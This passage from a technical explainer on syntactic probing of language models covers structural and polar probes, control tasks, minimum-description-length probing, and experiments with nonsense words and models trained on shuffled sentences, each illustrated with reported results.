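| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| The same, averaged with nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 |
| The same, passed through an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |
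| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 |

The low scores show how much the probe could have learned from its training trees alone. With vectors that lack context, it scored far below the chain baseline, and averaging in the neighboring words' vectors raised it barely above that baseline. Hewitt and Manning concluded that the probe is too simple to parse on its own.

The untrained recurrent layer, which has random parameters, is a tougher comparison. The probe scores 59.8 on it, 11 points more than the chain, and the resulting trees were mostly chains with simple deviations. So about 17 of ELMo's 77 points clearly come from training. Hewitt and Manning didn't test an untrained BERT, so we can't make the same subtraction for the best scores in the table.

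Nearness alone can't explain those scores, however. The chain's 48.9 is the share of links that join adjacent words. Even if the probe on BERT-large found all of those, it would still have to find about two thirds of the longer links to reach 82.5.

Hewitt and Manning also limited the number of dimensions that *B* could map to, and found that the probe did not improve beyond 64 to 128, although BERT-large's vectors have 1,024. The part of the tree that the probe can read therefore occupies a small subspace of the residual stream.

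A good score shows that the tree is linearly readable, meaning that one fixed linear map turns the vectors of any sentence into points whose distances approximate its tree. Hewitt and Manning deliberately chose this strict test, and they accept that a deep neural network in place of *B* would almost certainly parse better. Using distance also makes the result less dependent on annotation conventions, because the overall pattern of distances is much the same whether "near" governs "dogs" or "dogs" governs "near".

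The score doesn't show that the probe reads syntax rather than surface cues, or that the model uses what the probe reads. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt both, because it found that a model's probe score doesn't predict its accuracy on BLiMP's minimal pairs.

A low score is just as hard to interpret, because the tree could be present in a form that this probe can't extract. *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2021) argues that flat space is poorly suited to trees, and that probes that map words into a curved space are more sensitive to syntax. Coenen and colleagues' result weakens the claim about flat space, because squared distances in flat space can represent any tree exactly if there are enough dimensions.

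### Which layers, and which models

Hewitt and Manning got their best results from the middle of the network or a little above it. Newer models show a similar pattern. Agarwal and colleagues trained a structural probe on every layer of 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, after subtracting each word's starting vector to reduce the influence of word meaning. Scores typically peaked in the middle layers, and for most models the best layer was in the first half. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) reports that, across 13 probes, scores rose from the starting vectors to a plateau in the middle of the network, then declined moderately toward the output.

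The best UUAS of those 13 probes was only 56 to 67, well below BERT's in 2019. But these probes were tested on web text with Universal Dependencies trees, while Hewitt and Manning used newspaper text and the Stanford scheme, so the lower scores don't show that newer models encode less syntax.

Still, two-way models seem to have an advantage on the same text. One likely reason is that in BERT both words of a pair can adjust their vectors to fit the link, while a left-to-right mask lets only the later word do so.

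The probe's accuracy also varies widely between relations, which an average over all links doesn't show. Vigneaux and colleagues measured accuracy for each relation in five models, from BERT-base to GPT-J with 6 billion parameters, and found that the pattern was stable across the models. Accuracy tended to be lower for relations whose governors have more diverse vectors. Vigneaux and colleagues describe this as a limit on abstraction, because the variety of verbs shouldn't matter if the models represented "subject of" in a fully abstract way.

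### Reading the type and direction of a link

The structural probe can't distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat". In both, each noun is one link from the verb, and the distances don't show which noun is the subject.

Hewitt and Manning recovered the direction of links with a second probe. They trained a matrix so that the squared length of each word's mapped vector equals the word's depth, the number of links between it and the root. Of two linked words, the deeper one is the dependent. With BERT-large, this probe picked the correct root in 90.1% of sentences. With vectors that don't include context, it picked the correct root in 54.3%, probably because the root is usually a verb and a word's own vector is often enough to identify a verb. Depth doesn't distinguish subjects from objects, because both attach directly to the verb.

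The missing information might be in the angles. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), a survey, credits Chi and colleagues with the suggestion in 2020 that the difference between two words' vectors encodes their relation. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, built a probe on this idea. Their polar probe is again a single matrix *B*, but training now has two goals. Distances must match the tree, as before, and links of the same type must point the same way, while links of different types must be perpendicular. For the difference vectors *e* and *e′* of two links, the second goal is to minimize the average of

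$$\big(\cos(Be,\,Be')-t\big)^2,\qquad t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the links have the same type}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

After training, the researchers average the mapped vectors for each type of link to get a typical direction for subjects, another for objects, and so on. They assign a new link the type whose typical direction is closest to parallel with it. Whether the two point the same way or opposite ways shows which word is the governor.

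The polar probe can't fully meet both goals. "The cat near the dogs sleeps" has two determiner links. If the step from "The" to "cat" is identical to the step from "the" to "dogs", then the determiners are as far apart as the nouns, at a squared distance of 1, although the determiners are 3 links apart in the tree. In practice the compromise does little harm, since the polar probe's UUAS matched the structural probe's.

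Diego-Simón and colleagues used a score called AUC to measure how well direction separates the types of link. AUC is the probability that two links of the same type are more alike in direction than two links of different types, and random guessing gives 50%. The polar probe scored 95% and the structural probe 74%. A polar probe on a model with random parameters scored 50%, so the probe can't create the pattern by itself.

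The raw vectors reached 80% without any probe. The researchers think this is probably because words of the same class, such as nouns or verbs, cluster together. The difference between an article's vector and a noun's is then much the same whether or not the two words are linked. Part of the 95% may therefore reflect word classes rather than relations between words, although the distances still have to determine which words are linked.

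The strictest measure counts a link only if its two words, direction and type are all correct. On this measure, the polar probe scored 70.2% on BERT-large, 62.9% on Llama 2 7B and 60.6% on Mistral 7B, all at layer 16, the best layer in each model. Its score on Llama 2 was roughly double the structural probe's, as expected, because the structural probe was not trained to identify types or directions. The polar probe worked best with about 128 dimensions, close to the number Hewitt and Manning found.

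Diego-Simón and colleagues also checked whether a clause keeps its geometry when the sentence gets longer. They compared "The book fascinates my teacher" with versions that insert "that the boy reads" or "that the boy besides the car reads" after "book". The points for the main clause's words were in almost the same places each time. This would be expected if the points depend on grammatical roles rather than positions in the sentence, but the evidence is a two-dimensional plot of sentences built from templates.

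The type of grammatical link between two words can also be read from attention weights. Coenen and colleagues gave a linear classifier the weights between two linked words in all 144 heads of BERT-base, and it identified the correct relation out of 30 in 71.9% of cases. So the residual stream and the attention weights contain overlapping information about the tree, as we would expect if the heads help to build it.

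### Does the tree grow from the bottom up?

A score for each layer shows where the tree is most readable, but not the order in which its parts appear. *Derivational Probing* (2025) separates the links between the main verb and its direct dependents from the links inside phrases. In the running example, the link between "cat" and "sleeps" is of the first kind, and the other four are inside the subject phrase.

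The method trains a structural probe for each layer on a weighted average of the vectors from all layers up to that one. It then computes an expected layer for each part of the tree. With $S(\ell)$ for the UUAS of that part at layer ℓ and *L* for the number of layers,

$$E=\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\ell\,\big(S(\ell)-S(\ell-1)\big)}{S(L)-S(0)}.$$

If the score for subject phrases rose by 20 points at layer 2 and by 10 points at layer 5, and stayed flat elsewhere, the expected layer would be (2 × 20 + 5 × 10) / 30 = 3.

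The researchers applied this to 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia. In both sizes of BERT, the main structure had a higher expected layer than the subject, object and prepositional phrases in all four sentence patterns they tested. BERT seems to assemble phrases first, then connect them to the verb. In GPT-2, the expected layers were close together, which suggests that phrases and main structure emerge in parallel.

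Links inside a phrase tend to be shorter than links to the main verb, so the bottom-up order might arise because BERT connects near words before distant ones. The expected layer doesn't show whether the order depends on phrase structure or distance. Separating the two would require sentences in which the links inside a phrase are longer than the link to the main verb.

The same study tested whether the order matters for agreement, using sentences like "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes". BERT-base preferred the correct verb form in 984 of 1,000 pairs and BERT-large in 983. In BERT-base's failures, the main structure appeared earlier than in its successes, while in BERT-large's failures it appeared later. The researchers infer that there is a best time to connect subject and verb, and that a model can do so too early or too late. This is still a hypothesis, because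 the two models had only 16 and 17 failures and showed opposite patterns.

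## Does a high probe score show syntax or only surface cues?

The structural probe recovers 82.5% of the links in newspaper sentences from BERT-large, but part of that score could come from something other than syntax in the model. The probe might have learned to parse from its training trees, or it might rely on the words' meanings or on how close together they are. Researchers have devised tests for each of these possibilities. Probing also seems to have become less popular. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 studies in *The Grammar of Transformers* and counted 27 probing studies of two-way models in 2022 and 11 in 2023. They think growing awareness of the method's limits may be the reason.

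### Can the probe memorize the answers?

A probe learns from correct answers, so it may score well by memorizing facts about individual words. For example, "the" almost always depends on a noun shortly after it, and a probe that recognizes "the" can use this pattern even if the language model represents no grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorize. A control task has the same kind of answers as the real task, but the answers are random and depend only on the word. To build one for finding each word's governor, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of three rules at random: point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last word. If "cat" gets the rule "first word" and "near" gets "last word", then in "The cat near the dogs sleeps" the correct answers are "The" for "cat" and "sleeps"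 for "near". The rules have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe has to memorize them word by word.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A probe that finds 92% of governors and gets 90% of the control answers right has a selectivity of 2 points. A probe that finds 88% of governors but gets only 60% of the control answers right has a selectivity of 28 points. The second probe is less accurate, but it is better evidence about the language model because it has less capacity to succeed by memorizing.

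Hewitt and Liang tested several kinds of probe on the first layer of ELMo. A linear probe applies one matrix to a word's vector, and a bilinear probe uses one matrix to score a pair of words. The others are small neural networks with a hidden layer. Accuracies are in percent.

| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word class, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
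| Word class, neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Word class, network with a much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Governor, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Governor, bilinear with dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Governor, neural network | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

For word classes such as noun and verb, the linear probe is as accurate as the network and memorizes far less. For governors, the network scores 3 points higher than the plain bilinear probe, but it does better on the random rules than on real grammar. The extra links it finds might reflect information that ELMo encodes nonlinearly, or the network might have learned them itself. Dropout, which randomly hides part of the input during training, made the bilinear probe much more selective but had little effect on the networks' selectivity.

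Even when a probe's selectivity is low, memorization may not explain its whole score on the real task. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the bilinear probe found 79.9% of governors on an untrained recurrent layer and 89.7% on ELMo's first layer, so ELMo's training added about 10 points.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe predicted word classes slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to identify, which helps a probe that memorizes. A small difference in accuracy between layers is therefore weak evidence about where a model represents grammar.

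The control task assumes that the language model's vectors contain nothing that helps predict the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its method, which turns the probing question into a prompt for the model, scored 74.48% on random word-class labels, although another test in the study had suggested that the method learns little by itself. The score may be high because the vectors identify the words, which makes any label that depends only on the word easier to recover.

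A probe with high selectivity could still use a shortcut other than memorizing words, such as favoring nearby words, because the control answers don't depend on distance. A control can target position instead. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which probes the internal states of models that reason step by step, gives all states at the same position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by reading the position. A similar control for syntax could give the same random label to all pairs of words that are equally far apart.

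### Counting bits instead of errors

A probe's accuracy doesn't show how much work the probe has to do. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring this work in bits. In their setup, Alice has a model's vectors and the correct label for each, while Bob has only the vectors. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible, and she can use a probe to compress them. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of 1/2, sending it takes 1 bit, and if the probability is 1/8, it takes 3 bits. With 45 word classes and no probe, each label takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits.

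Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the message has to cover its cost too. In one version of the method, Alice sends the first few labels without compression. She and Bob then each train the same probe on those labels, use it to compress the next block, retrain it on everything sent so far, and continue. With $t_i$ for the number of labels sent after block *i*, *K* for the number of possible labels and *S* for the number of blocks, the total length is

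$$L=t_1\log_2 K\;-\;\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_i\big(y_{t_i+1},\ldots,y_{t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1},\ldots,x_{t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels, *x* stands for the vectors and *y* for their labels. If the vectors have a clear structure with respect to the labels, the probe predicts well after a few examples and the message is short. A probe that has to memorize each word predicts badly for longer, and the early blocks cost many more bits.

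On ELMo's first layer, a neural network probe scored a similar 97.5% on word classes and 91.9% on the random control labels, but the message took 96 kilobits for the word classes and 515 for the control labels. A different version of the method, which explicitly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's parameters, gave 85 and 470. Accuracy was misleading on ELMo's word vectors without context, where the probe scored higher on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). The message for the random labels was still much longer, at 302 kilobits against 173. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on these vectors. Accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight of them, but the message for the real labels was shorter in all ten.

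They also applied the method to dependency relations. The probe received two linked words and had to name the relation between them, such as subject or object:

| Vectors | Accuracy (%) | Message length (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors without context | 80.9 | 175 |
| ELMo's first layer, random parameters | 90.3 | 106 |
| ELMo's first layer, trained | 94.0 | 74 |

Training raises accuracy by less than 4 points over random parameters but shortens the message by 30%, so accuracy understates the effect of training. A model with random parameters still saves 69 of the 101 kilobits that the trained model saves relative to words without context, probably because even a random mixture of neighboring words helps to identify a relation. This test doesn't cover the harder part of parsing, which is finding out which words are linked.

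### Sentences made of nonsense words

A probe can be right by using the meanings of words instead of grammar. In "The cat near the dogs sleeps", it might link "cat" to "sleeps" because cats sleep. The linguist Noam Chomsky separated grammar from meaning in 1957 with the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but makes no sense.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, trained probes on ordinary English and tested them on sentences whose nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs they had replaced with made-up words. The running example might become "The blick near the dorfs glips". Words such as "the" and "near" stay, as do endings such as the plural "-s", so an English speaker can still see that "blick" is the subject. The correct tree doesn't change, so a probe that relied on grammar alone should do equally well on both versions.

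The researchers tested the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 with two probes: the structural probe and a perceptron probe, which is trained directly to predict the tree's links. The perceptron probe's UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points on the nonsense sentences. With BERT, it still scored 20.4 points above a baseline that combines context-free word vectors with positions.

The structural probe lost most of its advantage over a baseline that uses one fixed tree for each sentence length, built from the links most common in the training data. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored both by the correlation between predicted and true tree distances. BERT's lead fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 for a chain of neighboring words.

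So the probes use meaning, but Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that the models lack syntax. A probe trained on ordinary sentences is likely to learn to use meaning where it helps, and may then fail without it even if the vectors contain the tree. Made-up words are also unfamiliar to the language model, and its tokenizer probably splits many of them into odd pieces. A fairer test would also train the probe on nonsense sentences, but the researchers didn't have enough made-up words for that. BERT's lead of 20.4 points is therefore more informative than the drop, since meaning can explain little of the lead.

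The fixed tree does well partly because five words can form only 125 different trees without directions or labels, and some of these are much more common than others. Adding directions and 36 types of link raises the number to over a billion. A probe that also has to predict the direction and type of each link, as the polar probe does, gains less from guessing a common shape.

### How far nearness explains the score

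A third surface cue that could explain a high probe score is how close the words are to each other. In 2025, Diego-Simón and colleagues tested structural and polar probes on 80,000 sentences in which they controlled the distance between subject and verb. They used vectors from layer 16 of Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large.

One set of sentences puts only adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". These sentences have simple grammar and no other noun that could be the subject, yet three intervening words cut the probes' accuracy on the subject link by about 0.4, where 1 means the probe always finds the link. The polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's. The researchers suspect that the polar probe relies less on how close words are because it has to identify types of link.

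The probe also does better on nearby words when clauses are nested. "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves" has three subjects and three verbs. "Fox" and "protects" are the most deeply nested pair, but they are adjacent, while "mouse" and "moves" are nine positions apart. The probe is most accurate on the innermost pair, where it should be least accurate if nesting were the main difficulty. Depth still matters, since accuracy on adjacent pairs falls as the nesting gets deeper.

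An attractor next to the verb causes even more errors. In sentences with one prepositional phrase, such as "some neighbours by some boys rest", the polar probe produced more wrong trees than right ones. It tended to link the verb to both nouns, which rules out the correct link between the nouns because a tree can't contain a loop. The problem was smaller in BERT, where attention runs in both directions.

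The probe seems to combine nearness with agreement, which is a grammatical cue but also easy to see on the surface. It did worse when both nouns had the same number, as in "The cat near the dog sleeps", than when only the subject matched the verb. It also made more errors when the researchers replaced the verb with the ungrammatical form. If the probe simply picked the nearest noun, neither change would matter.

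The probes' bias toward nearby words may come partly from their training. Links between neighbors are by far the most common in the corpus the researchers used, so a probe loses little by favoring them. Even so, both probes recovered links in ordinary text far better than a baseline that used only the distance between words, and better than the models' vectors did without a probe. The bias therefore doesn't produce the trees by itself.

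*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* provides evidence of a different kind that probes pick up more than nearness. The researchers compared questions such as these:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In all three questions, the pronoun before the last verb is one link away from it in the syntax tree, and in the first and third it is also right next to the verb. A probe that measured only tree distance and closeness in the sentence should give the same distance for those two questions, but in all 13 models (1 to 27 billion parameters) the distance was shorter in the third than in the first at most layers. It was longer in the second, though the extra word "to" might account for that.

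"He ate" also differs from "him eat" in the form of both words, so the researchers ran an activation patching test. They swapped the internal vectors of the verbs that introduce the clause, such as "think" and "expect", without changing the question's words. In 8 of the 13 models, the measured distance between "what" and the pronoun and the distance between the pronoun and its verb then changed in opposite directions. How close the words are in the sentence can't explain this, because their positions stayed the same. The differences between the questions were modest, roughly 5% to 20% of the usual distance, and the researchers leave open whether the models' predictions depend on them.

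### Why some relations are easier than others

Distance also accounts for much of the difference between grammatical relations. Vigneaux and colleagues fitted a regression to the structural probe's accuracy on 42 relations. For BERT-base, the predicted accuracy of a relation is

$$1.045-0.252\,m+0.163\,s-0.082\,H,$$

where *m* is the mean logarithm of the distance between the linked words, *s* is the standard deviation of that logarithm, and *H* measures how varied the relation's governors are. If a relation's words move from being neighbors to being four positions apart, the predicted accuracy falls by about 0.35. A wider spread of distances raises accuracy when the mean stays the same, because such relations tend to include more short links.

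*H* is a form of entropy that accounts for similarity. If a relation has two equally common governors whose vectors have nothing in common, its *H* is 1 bit. As the vectors become more alike, *H* falls toward 0. Each additional bit lowers the predicted accuracy by about 8 points. The variety of the dependents had no comparable effect.

Together, the three quantities explain about 74% of the variation between relations in BERT-base and between 61% and 75% across the five models. Frequency is not the main reason for the differences. Passive auxiliaries ("was eaten") are about as common in the data as adverbial clauses ("because I forgot"), but the probe recovers the auxiliaries much better.

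The 74% refers to differences between relations, not to the share of the probe's accuracy that comes from surface cues. Distance also correlates with structure, since an adverbial clause is both far from its governor and a complete clause. A regression on 42 relations can't fully separate distance from structure.

Vigneaux and colleagues repeated the analysis on a RoBERTa model trained on shuffled text. The regression explained only 19.5% of the variation for this model, and distance had almost no effect. They conclude that the pattern isn't an artifact of the scoring or of the annotated sentences. But the probe recovered only 9.3% of the links from this model, so accuracy had very little room to fall with distance, and the comparison is weak evidence about where the pattern comes from.

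The effect of varied governors seems to conflict with another finding by Diego-Simón and colleagues, who reported that the predictability of individual words hardly affects the probe's accuracy. They measured each word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it in context. A more surprising governor made the probe slightly more accurate, and a more surprising dependent made it slightly less accurate.

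The two results are compatible because surprisal describes a word in one sentence, while variety describes a relation across the corpus. In "The cat near the dogs votes", "votes" is very surprising, but it is an ordinary verb, so its vector probably resembles those of other verbs. A probe that has learned to connect subjects to such vectors can still find the link. But if a relation has many dissimilar governors, the same matrix has to fit all of them and will fit some badly, even predictable ones.

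This may also explain why nonsense words hurt probe performance so much. Based on their result, Diego-Simón and colleagues expected probes to handle nonsensical sentences better than long links. That may be true of "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", in which every word is real. But a made-up word like "glips" poses another problem besides being unexpected, because the model has to construct a vector for a word that probably never appeared in its training data.

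### Do better trees go with better grammar?

These tests all concern the information a probe picks up. Agarwal and colleagues examined whether probe scores are related to model behavior. If a model relies on the tree that a probe finds, one might expect models with higher probe scores to do better on BLiMP's minimal pairs.

Their 32 open models include left-to-right models, two-way models and models that combine both kinds of attention. The researchers trained three syntactic probes on Wall Street Journal sentences and applied them to the grammatical sentence in each BLiMP pair. The first was the structural probe, and the second, the orthogonal probe, has the same goal but can only rotate the vectors and then stretch or shrink each dimension. The third, the governor probe, picks each word's governor, so its score, unlike the other two, depends on the direction of each dependency.

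Probe scores and grammar could correlate just because some models have better vectors for every purpose. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a control probe unrelated to sentence structure. It predicts how far apart two words of the same class are in GloVe, an older set of vectors that gives each word the same vector in every context.

They then fitted a line that predicts each model's BLiMP accuracy from its probe score:

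| Probe | Slope | *p* | Adjusted *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Governor | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control (at the structural probe's layer) | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |

A slope of 0.133 means that a model with a UUAS 10 points higher would score 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. The *p* value of 0.117 means that a slope at least this far from zero would arise about 12% of the time if there were no relationship. In every row, the probe score explains under 5% of the variation between models, as measured by adjusted *R*², which corrects for chance. The control probe does almost as well as the structural probe, although it measures no syntax.

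The results were similar when Agarwal and colleagues examined BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena one by one. Among the three syntactic probes, only the structural and orthogonal probes significantly predicted accuracy, and only on reflexive pronouns, as in "Many girls insulted themselves". But the control probe also significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, for no obvious reason. With so many comparisons, an isolated correlation could easily be a coincidence. For subject-verb agreement, where the tree should matter most, the slopes of all three syntactic probes were slightly negative and not significant.

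Two further tests compared sentences within each model. In one, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the probe found the critical link, the one that should decide the minimal pair, when the model preferred the grammatical sentence. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the critical link joins "prints" to "aggravate". A model that attached the verb to "vase" instead would predict "aggravates". The researchers chose four difficult sets of pairs, two on agreement and two on questions such as those with "what". In three of the sets, the probe's success or failure on the link matched the model's success or failure on the pair only 40% to 60% of the time for most models.

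The other test used the whole tree. For each of BLiMP's 67 sets, the researchers compared the UUAS of sentences from pairs a model got right with that of sentences from pairs it got wrong. In just 8 sets, at least five of the 32 models had significantly higher UUAS for the pairs they got right.

### What a null result can say about one model

These results are a good reason not to use probe scores to measure how well a model handles grammar, but they are much weaker evidence that an individual model doesn't use its syntax tree.

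The comparison between models is imprecise. A slope of 0.133 with a *p* value of 0.117 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.30, so the data are compatible with no relationship, but also with a gain of 3 points on BLiMP for every 10 more points of UUAS.

Even a slope of exactly zero would not show whether each model uses the tree. All 32 models might represent the tree well enough for BLiMP and use it to choose the verb, with their remaining errors coming from rare words or from phenomena that need more than a tree. A few extra points of UUAS would then make no difference. Conversely, a strong correlation could arise among models that never use the tree, if better training improves their vectors and their grammar independently.

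The sentence-by-sentence tests avoid this problem, but the 40% to 60% match is less damning than it seems, because how often two outcomes match depends on how common each is. If a probe finds the critical link in 30% of sentences and the model gets 80% of the pairs right, the outcomes can match at most 50% of the time, even if the model succeeds on every sentence where the probe does. If the outcomes were unrelated, they would match 38% of the time. A match rate therefore needs to be compared with the rate expected by chance for that model and set of sentences.

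The probe's errors also make the comparison harder to interpret. "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" has an attractor right next to the verb, an arrangement that Diego-Simón and colleagues found difficult for probes. If a model gives "aggravate" a higher probability than "aggravates" but the probe links the verb to "vase", the model may have represented the subject correctly in a way the probe can't detect.

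That could happen if the information about grammaticality isn't stored as distances. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) describes probes trained on BLiMP to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences directly. On a separate set of synthetic sentences, the probes scored an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98 (chance is 0.5) in six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. So models can encode whether a sentence is grammatical in a form that probes can easily read, regardless of how good a tree a structural probe finds in them.

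Agarwal and colleagues didn't test whether changing the syntax tree represented inside a model also changes its choice of verb. Such tests are still uncommon, and Graichen and colleagues found that only 19% of studies use interventions.

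## Do models trained on shuffled sentences still learn syntax?

A more drastic way to check what a probe detects is to train a model on text with most of the syntax removed. English mainly uses word order to show who did what to whom. A model trained only on scrambled sentences can learn which words occur together, but it has little chance to learn which noun is the subject. If a probe finds nearly the same syntax tree in that model as in an ordinary one, the probe's score is poor evidence that the ordinary model learned syntax.

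In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) ran this experiment with RoBERTa. They took 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia articles, moved every word in each sentence to a new random position, and trained the model from scratch on the result. In milder versions, they kept groups of two, three or four neighboring words together and shuffled the groups. As a control, they trained another model on words drawn at random according to their frequency, so it couldn't learn which words tend to appear in the same sentence.

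### Two tests that disagree

The researchers first fine-tuned each model on normal sentences for language-understanding tasks, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. They then trained a probe to find each word's governor. Finally, they tested agreement without further training by hiding the verb in sentences with an attractor and checking whether the model gave the correct form a higher probability than the wrong one, where guessing would score 50%.

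| Training text | Average loss on understanding tasks (points) | Dependency probe (UAS) | Agreement with an attractor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | – | 80.4 | 91.2 |
| Four-word groups shuffled | 1.3 | 78.0 | 66.9 |
| Single words shuffled | 3.3 | 69.3 | 59.0 |
| Randomly drawn words | 18 | 74.2 | 65.4 |

The model trained on shuffled four-word groups does nearly as well as the normal one on the syntax probe, but judging by the agreement test, it has lost most of its ability to find the subject.

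One reason for the disagreement is that the probe itself trains on 12,543 sentences in normal order, with their correct trees. The probe scored 74.2 even on the model trained on randomly drawn words, whose training text contained no real sentences. This score shows roughly how much the probe learns from its own training sentences. It is higher than the score for the model trained on shuffled single words, but that model's scores varied by about 6 points between training runs, so the difference means little. In the agreement test, the model has to choose the verb using only what it learned from the scrambled text.

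The tests also depend on different links. The attachment score counts every link, and many are short enough to fit inside a four-word group. In "The cat near the dogs sleeps", "cat" and "sleeps" span five words, so no group of four can contain both. A model trained on such groups receives "cat", "dogs" and "sleeps" in the same sentence, but not in an order that shows which noun the verb agrees with.

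Fine-tuning hides the damage, as training a probe does. When Sinha and colleagues also shuffled the fine-tuning sentences and then tested on normal ones, accuracy barely changed on two tasks but dropped noticeably on the rest. The tasks where it dropped need word order, and the shuffled models must have learned to use it during fine-tuning. The most striking case is PAWS, where the task is to judge whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing. The model trained on shuffled words scored 89.7% after normal fine-tuning, against 94.5% for the ordinary model.

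Sinha and colleagues also trained classifiers on vectors for whole sentences. The shuffled model did better than the normal one at predicting the depth of a sentence's tree (40.2% against 36.0%), but much worse at detecting that two neighboring words had been swapped (58.4% against 81.8%). Some agreement tests showed a gap between the models, but on one set of sentences with random substitute words they scored 68.1% and 68.7%, although the normal model's results on that set varied widely.

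### Order clues that survive shuffling

The shuffled models did far better than a model trained on normal text without position embeddings, the vectors that give RoBERTa each token's position. That model scored only 57.2% on PAWS. This is puzzling because positions in shuffled text should be useless. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues, 2022) found several reasons why they are still useful.

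Shuffled text still carries some information about order, mainly because Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before the tokenizer split some of them into pieces. If "bookshelf" becomes "books", "he" and "lf", those three tokens stay together in the right order wherever the word lands. The model can therefore learn from shuffled text that adjacent positions belong together.

Shuffling a short sentence also leaves some words next to their original neighbors by chance. For example, only two rearrangements of "The cat sleeps" move every word, "cat sleeps The" and "sleeps The cat", and each preserves one pair of neighbors. Sentence length provides a weaker clue, because some words are more common in short sentences and so appear more often at early positions. In small models trained on text shuffled after splitting, the position embeddings still had some structure. Also removing the connection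 between vocabulary and sentence length eliminated that structure.

To test whether this information reaches the models' activations, they trained a linear classifier on the final-layer vectors of two words from a normal sentence to predict which word came first. They trained a second linear model to predict a word's position in the sentence, and tested it only on words missing from its training data.

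| Model | Which word came first, 2,000 examples (%) | Same, 10,000 examples (%) | Position (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 81.5 | 80.4 | 0.68 |
| Single words shuffled | 66.0 | 71.8 | 0.60 |
| No position embeddings | 50.4 | 50.2 | 0.03 |

The shuffled model's vectors clearly carry information about the order of the words in the input. But a model could do well on both tests without having learned that English subjects usually come before their verbs.

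The results for attention heads are similar. For every head, Ravishankar and colleagues measured the distance between each token and the token it attended to most. Heads in the shuffled model favored adjacent tokens from the first layer on, while those in the model without position embeddings spread their attention more evenly over distances. Heads that attend to neighbors can develop without normal sentences, so finding them in an ordinary model is not evidence that it has learned grammar.

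This preference for neighbors may also explain the dependency scores. When Ravishankar and colleagues grouped links by length, the probe's accuracy on the shuffled model was closest to its accuracy on the normal model when the linked words were adjacent. But Vigneaux and colleagues, who used a different probe, could not detect a regular decline with distance in the shuffled model, so the explanation remains uncertain.

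On two reasoning and reading tasks, the shuffled model lost less than 2 points on average, much as Sinha and colleagues had found. On six harder tasks, which depend more on context, it lost 8.1 points on average. One type of question asks whom a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". Either man could equally well be the one explaining, so the model has to use word order to work out who explained the theory to whom. On WinoGrande, a set of such questions with many easy cues removed, accuracy fell from 62.9% to 55.7% (guessing would score 50%). Fine-tuning on normal sentences didn't make up for what these models had missed in training.

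### When the onion chops the chef

Training on shuffled sentences doesn't hurt a model's performance on many tasks, because the words alone usually reveal the meaning. Anyone given "chef", "chopped" and "onion" can guess who did the chopping. Sinha and colleagues point out that a model might reconstruct the most likely order from such clues, but syntax concerns the order a sentence actually has, which differs from the likely order in "The onion chopped the chef".

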